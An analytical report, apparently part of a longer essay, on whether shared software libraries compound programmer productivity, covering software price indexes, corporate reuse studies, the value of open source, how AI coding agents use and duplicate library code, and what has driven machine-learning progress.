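Prices and productivity are a better test of the feedback claim than counts of code, because they can show whether libraries save labour. If libraries save labour, a program that does a given job should take fewer hours to make each year, and competition should force sellers to pass some of that saving on to buyers.

Software prices fall more slowly than productivity rises, because programmers' wages go up. If the hours needed to write a program halve every six years, as Kurzweil estimated, its price falls by 11% a year when wages stay the same, but by 9% when wages rise by 2% a year.

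Both measures are hard to apply to software. Most software has no market price, because firms write it themselves or pay someone to write it for them. Prepackaged software, which publishers sell in identical copies, made up only 25% to 30% of the market, the economist Dale Jorgenson said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S. Economy* (2006). Software also has no natural unit that stays the same from year to year, as a tonne of steel does. A new version of a spreadsheet program does more than the old one, and someone has to decide how much more.

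That decision can reverse the result. Another speaker at the National Research Council symposium, Ernst Berndt, presented three estimates for personal computer operating systems between 1987 and 2000. The average price rose by about 1% a year. When Berndt and his colleagues compared only like with like from one year to the next, prices fell by about 6% a year. When they estimated a value for each feature and adjusted for improvements, prices fell by about 16% a year, halving every four years.

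### What the price indexes show

Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, reports that the official US index of software prices, published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, fell by 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022. He thinks this understates the decline, and estimates that the price of software produced by organisations' own IT departments fell by 4.2% a year from 2007 to 2021. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Asset Prices*, also found faster declines than the official ones. For comparison, Jorgenson said that computer prices had fallen by about 15% a year since computers first went on sale.

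| Prices | Period | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, official US index | 2007–2022 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| Software, Byrne and Corrado | 1994–2004 | 5.5% | 12 years |
| Software, Byrne and Corrado | 2004–2008 | 3.5% | 19 years |
| Software, Byrne and Corrado | 2008–2015 | 4.1% | 17 years |
| Software from IT departments, Fleming | 2007–2021 | 4.2% | 16 years |
| Computers | Several decades to the early 2000s | About 15% | 4 years |

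None of the estimates shows software prices falling nearly fast enough to halve every six years. Wages explain only part of the gap. Fleming reports that developers' wages rose by 2% a year from 2007 to 2021. If labour were the only cost, the official index would imply that productivity doubled every 18 years, and Byrne and Corrado's latest figure would imply that it doubled every 11. Their estimates also show no acceleration, although the stock of shared code grew enormously over the same two decades.

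### How statisticians build the index

For prepackaged software, the BEA starts with prices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects from publishers. When a publisher releases a greatly improved version, the BLS asks what the improvements cost to develop and how many licences of the old version it sold. It uses the cost per licence as the value of the improvement.

This method can miss the savings from libraries. Suppose a new feature would cost $10 per licence to write from scratch, but a library reduces that to $1. The BLS counts $1 of improvement instead of $10, even though customers get the same feature. Price indexes also tend to miss the saving when a firm replaces a paid program with a free one, because they track each product's price separately.

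The BEA tries to correct for missed improvements by subtracting about 3.2 percentage points a year from the BLS figure. Byrne and Corrado subtract 4.15 points, based on research into desktop programs between 1998 and 2003. They apply the same correction to the software that large organisations run on their servers, because they found no price studies of it.

Custom and in-house software has no list price, so statisticians start with what it costs to make and then assume a rate of productivity growth. The BEA at first used costs alone, so its index rose with programmers' wages even if the programmers were getting faster. By the time of the symposium, it weighted costs at 75% and the price index for prepackaged software at 25%.

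The BEA had also tried to measure productivity directly, using data on more than 2,000 projects. The data gave each project's size in function points, a unit based on what a program does for its users rather than its length. But the data did not include the projects' costs, and the productivity figures were too volatile to use.

Byrne and Corrado kept the BEA's later assumption that productivity in custom and in-house work improves half as much as in prepackaged software. They estimated that from 2008 to 2015, prepackaged software became 7.2% cheaper a year and the other two kinds 2.6% cheaper. These estimates depend heavily on the 4.15-point correction, a single figure from desktop software around 2000. Without it, the same formulas would give annual falls of about 3% for prepackaged software and 0.5% for the other two kinds.

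Fleming instead added up what IT departments pay for labour, equipment, software and cloud services, and subtracted an estimate of their efficiency gains. Of the 4.2% yearly fall in price, 3.6 percentage points came from cheaper inputs and only 0.6 from greater efficiency. Much of the 3.6 points came from cheaper computers and communications equipment, which supports Hanson's emphasis on hardware. But software makes up 59% of the capital in Fleming's model, so some of the saving comes from earlier software becoming cheaper, as the feedback argument predicts.

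Including open-source software changes Fleming's index by only about 0.1 points a year, although he calls such software an important source of downward pressure on prices.

### Why software once seemed to keep up with hardware

Jorgenson showed the symposium a chart in which prices for prepackaged software fell at rates comparable to those for computers between 1977 and 2000. He called this "a bit of a mystery", since software has no equivalent of Moore's law.

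The similarity may exist partly because the statisticians assumed it. According to Byrne and Corrado, the BEA calculated its software price series for the early years by multiplying the change in hardware prices by 0.6. If computers became 15% cheaper in a year, the index would show software becoming 9% cheaper, whatever had happened to actual software prices. This assumption cannot explain the whole pattern, because from the mid-1980s the BEA used research on the actual prices of desktop programs.

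A growing market can also lower software prices, even if programs take as many hours to write as before. When cheaper computers bring in more customers, publishers can spread the cost of writing a program over more copies, so the price of a copy can fall along with the price of hardware.

Competition also affects software prices. In Berndt's figures, the prices of office suites, compared like with like, did not fall overall in the first half of the period from 1984 to 2000, but fell by 27% a year in the second. Microsoft's rivals sharply cut the prices of their WordPerfect and Lotus suites from about 1997, so the fall doesn't mean that programmers suddenly became that much more productive. Microsoft's own prices fell by 7.8% a year between 1993 and 1997, but by only 0.6% a year over the next four years, according to research that Microsoft largely funded and used in a legal case.

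### What reuse saves inside firms

Studies of individual firms can show more directly whether reuse saves work. In the best-known early example, Lim (1994), in *Effects of reuse on quality, productivity, and economics*, described two reuse programmes at the computer company Hewlett-Packard. Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007), in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, summarise the costs he reported. Writing code so that others could reuse it cost 111% as much as writing it for one purpose, and fitting it into another product cost 19% as much as writing new code. If every project, including the first, pays that 19%, the cost per project falls as follows:

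| Projects that use the code | Cost per project, compared with writing it separately |
|---|---|
| 1 | 130% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 20% |
| No limit | 19% |

Reuse therefore saves money from the second project onward, but most of the possible saving is made by the tenth. However many projects share the code, reuse cannot cut the cost of this part of their work below about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, unless the cost of fitting the code into each project also falls.

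In practice, reuse programmes take time to pay off. One of Lim's two programmes recovered its costs in the second year, but the other took until the sixth. The slower one returned 216% of its cost over eight years and shortened time to market by 42%.

Mohagheghi and Conradi searched the research published between 1994 and 2005 and found 11 studies with measurements from industry, including Lim's. The table shows how many measured each outcome and how many found a significant improvement:

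| Outcome | Studies | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer defects for the amount of code | 6 | 5 |
| Less effort spent on corrections | 4 | 3 |
| Less effort to develop a module or product | 5 | 1 |
| Higher apparent productivity | 4 | 3 |
| Higher actual productivity | 2 | 1 |

The other four studies of development effort also reported savings, but did not test whether they were significant.

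Apparent productivity is all the code in a product, including reused code, divided by the hours worked. Actual productivity counts only new code. Suppose a team would need 400 hours to write a 10,000-line program. With 8,000 reused lines, it writes the other 2,000 in 80 hours and spends 20 hours fitting the reused code in. Its apparent productivity rises from 25 to 100 lines an hour, while its actual productivity falls from 25 to 20. The team finishes in a quarter of the time, so in this case apparent productivity measures the gain correctly. But if the program needed only 1,000 of the reused lines, the team could have written it without reuse in 3,000 lines and 120 hours. The true gain would then be 20%, although apparent productivity would still have quadrupled.

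One of the 11 studies, *An industrial study of reuse, quality, and productivity* (Frakes and Succi, 2001), found no clear gain even in apparent productivity. It examined four sets of program modules from different organisations. Modules with more reuse generally had higher quality, but the relationship between reuse and productivity differed from one set to another.

The evidence on defects is stronger. In one large study that Mohagheghi and Conradi reviewed, reusing components unchanged cut the effort spent on corrections by 88%, and reusing them with slight changes cut it by 35%. Extensively changed components had about as many defects as new code. In Mohagheghi and Conradi's own case study of a large telecoms product, reused components had significantly fewer faults for their size. They estimated that this reduced total effort by 20%. However, the remaining faults were more serious because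 they could interrupt the service.

None of these studies was a controlled experiment. Some compared similar projects with and without reuse, while others compared reused and new components. In the two largest component comparisons, the modules that programmers reused unchanged were smaller than the rest, so they may have been easier to get right. Firms are also more likely to publish their successes than failures.

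Few of the studies followed reuse over several years, which is their biggest gap on the question of feedback. They also mostly covered code that firms had written for themselves, and left out operating systems and the standard libraries of programming languages. They show that reuse can save work, but not whether the saving keeps growing as the stock of libraries grows. Later research has added case studies but has not filled this gap.

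### What open-source code would cost to replace

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimate the total saving from open-source software. According to The Stack, they found that writing the widely used code again once would cost $4.15 billion, while the firms that use it would together have to pay up to $8.8 trillion if each rewrote it for itself. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because so many firms use the same code. The paper also estimates that without open-source software, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

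The larger figure depends on an unrealistic alternative. If free code disappeared, many firms would buy a commercial library or share the cost of a new one, and others would do without.

The estimate also depends on how the code is valued. As Tidelift explains, Hoffmann and his colleagues started from the size of the code, so a long program counts for more than a short one that does the same job. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, code in the language Go accounts for more than $5 trillion of the $8.8 trillion. In *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* (2022), Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues, economists at the BEA and elsewhere, had already warned that no standard method exists for measuring the impact of open-source software.

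Even if the factor of 3.5 is right, it measures a level rather than a growth rate. If firms went from using no open-source code to today's amount over 30 years, their costs would have fallen by about 4% a year relative to a world without it. Once they used open-source code wherever they could, they would keep the saving but get no further growth from it. For open-source code alone to keep doubling productivity every six years, the factor would have to rise from 3.5 to about 63 over the next 25 years.

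### How work accumulates in 875 projects

*A large-scale analysis of production effort changes in software projects* (Szabados, 2024) looked for signs of acceleration in 875 large and popular projects on GitHub. It measured effort as the total number of lines developers had inserted or deleted since each project began. A quadratic curve fitted this total closely (an R² above 0.95) in 73% of the projects, and a straight line met the same standard in 41%. The two groups overlap because a quadratic curve can be almost straight.

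If a total grows with the square of time, the amount added each year rises by a constant number of lines, not by a constant percentage. A project might change 10,000 lines in its first year, 30,000 in its second and 50,000 in its third. If this pattern continued, the total would grow by about 20% a year after ten years and about 10% a year after twenty.

Szabados also examined some of the oldest projects and found no outside event in 25 years that clearly changed the pace of all of them. Over that period, computers became far faster, and developers gained better tools and online help. He concludes that the results challenge the belief in rapid, exponential improvements in efficiency.

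The data do not fully support that conclusion. Szabados did not test an exponential curve, and a quadratic curve can closely match ten years of exponential growth at 10% a year. He also counted changed lines of code rather than hours worked, and libraries can reduce the number of lines a feature needs. The study is good evidence that established projects seldom grow explosively, but it cannot show how much work each new feature takes.

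### What the figures imply for φ

In the equation for the stock of software, output per developer grows at approximately

φ · g − (1 − λ) · n

where g is the growth rate of the stock and n is the growth rate of the number of developers. If λ is 1, φ is simply productivity growth divided by the growth of the stock.

Fleming estimates that productivity in the software industry, measured as revenue per worker adjusted for prices, rose by 3.1% a year from 2002 to 2020 for software developers, programmers and testers, and by 2.5% for a broader group of computer workers. US spending on software, also adjusted for prices, rose by 9.3% a year from 2007 to 2023. If the stock of software grew as fast as spending, and the periods are comparable, the 3.1% figure gives a φ of about 0.34. The 3.1% and 9.3% rates also imply that the number of developers grew by about 6% a year.

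Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumptions | Approximate φ |
|---|---|
| Published figures, λ = 1 | 0.34 |
| Prices fell as fast as Fleming estimates, λ = 1 | 0.49 |
| Published figures, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Prices fell as fast as Fleming estimates, λ = 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Stock doubled every 22 months, like original files of public code, λ = 1 | 0.08 |

If prices fell faster than the published figures show, productivity and the stock both grew faster too, which raises φ. A lower λ also raises φ, as it does with the Open Hub data.

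These calculations attribute every gain in productivity to the existing stock, including gains from faster computers and better working methods, so libraries alone could have contributed less. Productivity rose by 5.7% a year from 2007 to 2010, then fell by 0.8% a year over the next five years even though the stock kept growing. Fleming links these swings to the recession and the hiring that followed it.

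Better price data could move the estimate of φ closer to 1, but could not bring it to 1 by themselves. If the stock grows at a steady rate while the number of developers rises by 6% a year, φ can equal 1 only if the extra developers add nothing to output.

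## Whether AI coding agents strengthen or weaken reuse

AI coding agents make it easier both to use a library and to write the same code from scratch. At Hewlett-Packard, fitting existing code into a product took 19% as much work as writing new code. At that rate, a function that takes ten hours to write takes 1.9 hours to reuse. If agents cut both times by 90%, reuse still saves time, but only 0.8 hours instead of 8.1. If they cut writing time by 90% and fitting time by only half, each job takes about an hour and reuse saves almost no time.

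Agents could strengthen reuse because they can search more libraries than any programmer knows, write the code that connects them and install updates. Better search alone would raise φ, as in the model of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl.

Agents could also weaken reuse by writing each function from scratch. Programmers would then have less reason to publish libraries, and a fix to one copy of a function would not reach the others. Software might still improve faster, but mainly because agents get more done with any given stock of software. This would raise the constant a, rather than φ, in the equation for that stock.

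### What agents import and install

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of them, but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. The table leaves out imports of libraries that come with the language:

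| Language | Pull requests | Imported an external library | Added a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Python | 7,190 | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Go | 10,107 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 37.2% | 6.1% |
| All four | 26,760 | 21.8% | 1.3% |

Agents therefore mostly used libraries that their projects had already installed. The import figures understate this use because they exclude new calls to libraries that a file already imported. Agents also used 3,988 different external libraries, so they did not rely on just a few.

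Twist and Zhang know of no established figure for how often people import libraries, but there is a comparison between agents and people for dependencies. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted dependency additions, removals and updates in the same collection of pull requests, which also includes 6,618 by people. Their totals imply that agents added about 0.7 dependencies per pull request and people about 4.5. But the people may have had different tasks, and a few pull requests that set up whole new projects could account for much of the gap.

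The two counts also differ. Singla and colleagues' totals imply that agents made about 24,000 additions, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that probably does not explain an elevenfold difference. Twist and Zhang's figure for TypeScript and JavaScript, nine pull requests out of 7,480, looks especially low because programmers in those languages add packages readily. The 1.3% is therefore uncertain. The comparison between agents and people is more useful, because Singla and colleagues counted both groups in the same way.

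The data also cast doubt on whether agents will keep libraries up to date. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known security flaw 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a flawed version, a fixed one was available. Agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

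### Whether agents reuse their own code

Many libraries begin as functions that a programmer reuses within one project. Researchers have tried for years to build AI systems that develop libraries in the same way. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, solved small programming problems and turned fragments that recurred in its solutions into functions. These functions helped it solve harder problems and build further functions, much like the modules in Arthur and Polak's circuits. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It saved programs that completed tasks so that it could reuse them, and its progress levelled off without this library.

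But a system can store functions without reusing them. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems that built libraries for solving mathematics problems. Their developers had reported higher accuracy, but the systems very seldom reused what they had learned. The gains seemed to come mainly from the systems correcting their mistakes and comparing several answers.

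Newer agents reuse much more of their own code, but less of it as a project goes on. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on 75 series of five programming tasks, set in established Python libraries. A reference solution for each task showed which existing functions were worth calling. In the second task of a series, agents called 84% of the relevant functions they had written earlier, but by the fifth they called only 69%.

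When agents did not call a function, they often rewrote its logic. Such duplicates appeared in 14% of the series after the first task and in 51% after the fifth. The share of tests passed barely changed, so a team that checked only the tests would not have noticed the duplication. The agents had almost always read their earlier code, so they knew about the functions they did not call.

Ma and colleagues then varied what they told one of the models about its earlier work:

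| Information in the task description | Own functions reused |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A list of the functions and what they do | 68% |
| The complete source code | 29% |

The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, so either the list or the encouragement could have caused the difference. Both take little effort to provide, which suggests that the habit of rewriting is fairly easy to change. The experiment had no human programmers for comparison, and a solution can be good without calling the same functions as the reference solution.

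Evidence from a real project also suggests that agents duplicate existing code more than people do. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) studied 617 pull requests in the Python project crewAI. They used an AI model to measure how closely each new function resembled an existing one in meaning, and gave each pull request the score of its closest match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the gap could come from the method, because a pull request with more new functions has more chances of a high score.

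By contrast, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found no clear increase in duplicated lines in 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The two results are compatible because the study's software detects blocks of nearly identical code and would miss a function that an agent had rewritten in different words.

Agents' code also seems less likely to last. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that developers later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.1% of those that people had added. The removed code had typically lasted 34 days if people wrote it but only three if agents did, which is too short for it to add much to the shared stock.

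### From more code to more software

Other programmers can usually build on a library only after someone releases it, so the number of releases matters more for the feedback than the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026 and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

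Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code C and human work H matter equally, that gives

output = (½ · C^−3 + ½ · H^−3)^(−1/3)

When code and human work are both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, unless people also do more or agents take over their part. The limit has the same cause as the one Brooks described.

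This bottleneck gives people who use agents a reason to keep using libraries, because calling a well-tested library leaves them less new code to review than having the agent write everything from scratch.

Demirer and colleagues also found a rise in new applications across four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store, but no rise in how much people used new applications in their first three months. Either the additional applications were poor or people had not yet found them.

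He et al. tracked changes within projects over time, comparing 806 that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. The adopters added 29% more lines on average, but the only clear gains came in the first two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

More complex code can slow later work, as Lanier and Lehman would have expected. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain in speed, so it explains only part of the slowdown. They suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor. Their data end in August 2025, and agents have improved greatly since.

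Later results are mixed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects that had saved their developers' conversations with AI tools. After adopting the tools, the projects had more active contributors and no broad decline in code quality. But they were mostly small and young, so maintenance problems may not have had time to appear. The paper also cites a study of autonomous agents by Agarwal and colleagues, which found lasting increases in warnings and complexity like those in the Cursor projects.

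Contributions from more people also take more coordination. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) used GitHub's records of which projects used its Copilot tool in 2021 and 2022, when it only completed code as people typed. Code contributions rose by 5.9%, but the time to discuss and integrate each one rose by 8%. That time rose more for occasional contributors, who knew the projects less well. Projects still integrated more contributions on time than before. Agents produce far more code than autocomplete did, so the burden on maintainers could now be much larger.

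### Who would maintain the libraries

Even if agents keep using libraries, people may stop publishing them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this risk. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI agent and letting it do most or all of the programming.

In the model, a developer pays to write a program before knowing how good it will be. The developer then shares it if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging, documentation and upkeep. Most open-source developers charge nothing for their code, but its users can bring them reputation, job offers, consulting work and sales of paid extras. The number of shared packages is proportional to

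reward per user / cost of sharing

Existing packages also make new ones cheaper to write. Koren and colleagues assume that existing software makes up a third of the inputs to new software and labour makes up two-thirds. With their preferred numbers, doubling the number of packages of the same quality cuts the cost of writing another by 14%. This feedback is far weaker than exponential growth would require, even before AI is added to the model.

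AI has two opposing effects. Suppose 70% of use goes through agents. Packages become about 49% more useful on average, which makes new software 12% cheaper to write. But an agent's user may never read a package's documentation, report a problem or learn who wrote it. If such users bring the developer no reward at all, the average reward per user falls by 70%, far more than the saving can offset. Koren and colleagues' formulas give these changes:

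| | AI helps developers, reward unchanged | AI users bring no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

The result depends on the assumption that only direct users bring a reward. The number of projects would fall unless AI users brought at least 84% as much reward as direct users. But users would be worse off only if AI users brought less than about 35% as much, because easier use makes up for some loss of variety. A moderate fall in rewards could therefore shrink open source and still leave its users better off.

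Some evidence supports the assumption. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a tool for designing web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. Koren and colleagues also cite an estimate that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. But Tailwind is a single case, and many developers have other reasons to share code. For example, a company that publishes a library it needs for its own products does not depend on visits to the documentation. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share revenue with the developers whose packages their agents use.

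The work of sharing a package matters just as much, but the model keeps it fixed. Agents can reduce this work by writing documentation, preparing releases and testing updates. If they cut it by 70%, the number of shared packages would not fall even if maintainers got no reward from AI users. Agents can also add work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text.

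The recent growth of package registries suggests that sharing has become easier, because in the model, AI that only helps developers would not increase the number of shared packages. This growth does not refute the prediction of long-term decline, though, because many of the new packages may have few users. The findings that AI tools brought more contributors to open-source projects do not refute it either, because neither Song and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues measured what maintainers earn.

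The model also leaves out the possibility that agents write functions instead of using packages. Malo and colleagues report a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. Software built this way may still rely on many open-source libraries, so the survey does not show whether reuse is falling.

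### Measuring what libraries save an agent

To find out whether agents strengthen or weaken reuse, researchers would need to measure how much libraries save an agent over the life of a program. They could have the same agent build a set of programs twice, once with any public library and once with only the language's standard library. The agent would then maintain both versions through a year's worth of new requirements, security fixes and incompatible updates. The researchers would add up the cost of computing and human review for each version.

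Repeating the test with newer agents would show whether better agents make reuse more or less valuable. If libraries reduced the total cost by 60% for an older agent and 80% for a newer one, reuse would be becoming more valuable. If the saving fell to 20%, reuse would be becoming less valuable, even if the work had become much cheaper both with and without libraries.

The test should use libraries newer than the agent's training data. Agents learn to program partly from public code, so an agent without access to a familiar library might reproduce much of it from memory. The test would then understate how much the agent benefits from shared code.

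## What has driven progress in machine learning

AI developers reuse code as much as other programmers do, but they spend far more on computing. Their models may have improved because chips do more calculation per dollar, developers buy more chips, algorithms and training data got better, or shared code made chips and algorithms easier to use. Researchers have published growth rates for chips, budgets and algorithms. The effect of shared code is harder to isolate because it appears as fuller use of chips or faster work on algorithms.

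### Better chips and larger budgets

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two growth rates gives about 5.2 (3.5 × 1.49), which is consistent with the fivefold growth in compute.

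Growth factors multiply, so dividing the credit between them requires logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log(3.5 × 1.49) = log 3.5 + log 1.49 = 0.544 + 0.173 = 0.717

Larger budgets account for 0.544 of the 0.717, or 76%, and cheaper computing for the other 24%. So about three-quarters of the progress that people credit to hardware comes from spending more on it. If budgets had stayed the same, cheaper computing would have raised training compute about sevenfold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at the actual rate.

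Two models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train in 2023 and that xAI's Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025, 12.5 times as much. Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute, so each dollar bought 1.9 times as much. The larger budget accounts for 80% of the increase in compute.

Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI, since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown about 1.7-fold a year, the length of a run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed just over a quarter of the growth in training compute.

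The spending figure is the weakest part of the calculation. An older Epoch series, which includes GPT-4 and Grok 4, shows training costs growing only 2.4-fold a year. Even at that rate, budgets would account for 69% of the combined growth. The price-performance figure covers only three years. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over the market. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year, which puts the chips' share of the combined growth between 20% and 29%. A longer comparison supports the central figure of about 49% a year, as NVIDIA's GB300 does about 37 times as much calculation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

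Hanson's argument that hardware sets the pace was about computers becoming cheaper. In machine learning, most of the growth in compute depends on companies deciding to buy more.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. If reaching a given test score took 900 units of compute in 2023 and 100 in 2025, algorithms improved ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. This figure normally includes the effect of better training data.

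The simplest way to estimate how fast algorithms improve is to compare individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calculates from such comparisons that algorithms improved two- to fivefold a year. But the method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, algorithms would improve 244 million-fold in a year.

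Other researchers fit a statistical model to many results at once. A difficulty is that old and new AI models have rarely taken the same tests, because developers stop using a test once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and tests on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and if α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests gave a capability for each model. Comparing those capabilities with training compute gave a rate of algorithmic progress.

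Ho's article collects the main estimates for language models, including work by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and adds a guess of his own:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
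| Scher (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are 80% intervals for Scher and Ho, and 95% intervals for the others. Summaries for policymakers also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives three- to sixtyfold.

The estimates have several weaknesses. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and they may tune models to do well on popular tests. The 2024 study also assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this could greatly distort the result, and Ho, who worked on the study, accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. On the other hand, most of the estimates largely miss gains from post-training, when developers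 teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Ho's higher guess is meant to include them.

Adding algorithms to the calculation for chips and budgets gives these shares of total progress:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Larger budgets | Cheaper computing | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3 times | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| 10 times | 32% | 10% | 58% |
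| 50 times | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Better chips contribute the least in every row. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses somewhat different rates, with chips improving 1.5-fold a year, investment growing 2.5-fold and algorithms improving threefold. On a logarithmic scale, chips then account for 17% of the combined growth, investment for 38% and algorithms for 45%.

Budgets matter much less for the cost of running a finished model, because a company can't make a single answer cheaper by buying more chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. For models with published weights, Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that hardware lowered the price about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold, so algorithms account for roughly 80% of the decline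 that the two explain. Much of the rest may come from competition between sellers and from developers spending more on training to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to reconcile with how little AI models seem to have changed. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times as efficient.

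Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They took a small modern Transformer, removed one innovation at a time, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. The innovations they tested included ways to represent word order, to keep the model's internal numbers within a workable range, and to adjust its parameters during training (the optimizer).

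Most of these innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold. But all the changes together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold, because some of them solved the same problems. Adding published estimates for three innovations that were not part of these tests, including better data, raises the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, almost 300 times as much.

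Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the difference comes from innovations that help more at larger scales. As their comparison of LSTMs and Transformers showed, the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. They extended the trend from small experiments to the size of a large training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
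| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The better balance between model size and the amount of training text corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to train very large models on too little text. Together with the Transformer, it accounts for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

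The main weakness of this conclusion is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The LSTM experiments stopped at less than 10^17 calculations, while the 2023 training run used 1.3 × 10^22, more than 100,000 times as many, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the total. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the experiments suggest. Even with the extrapolation, a 6.5-fold gap with the 2024 study remains.

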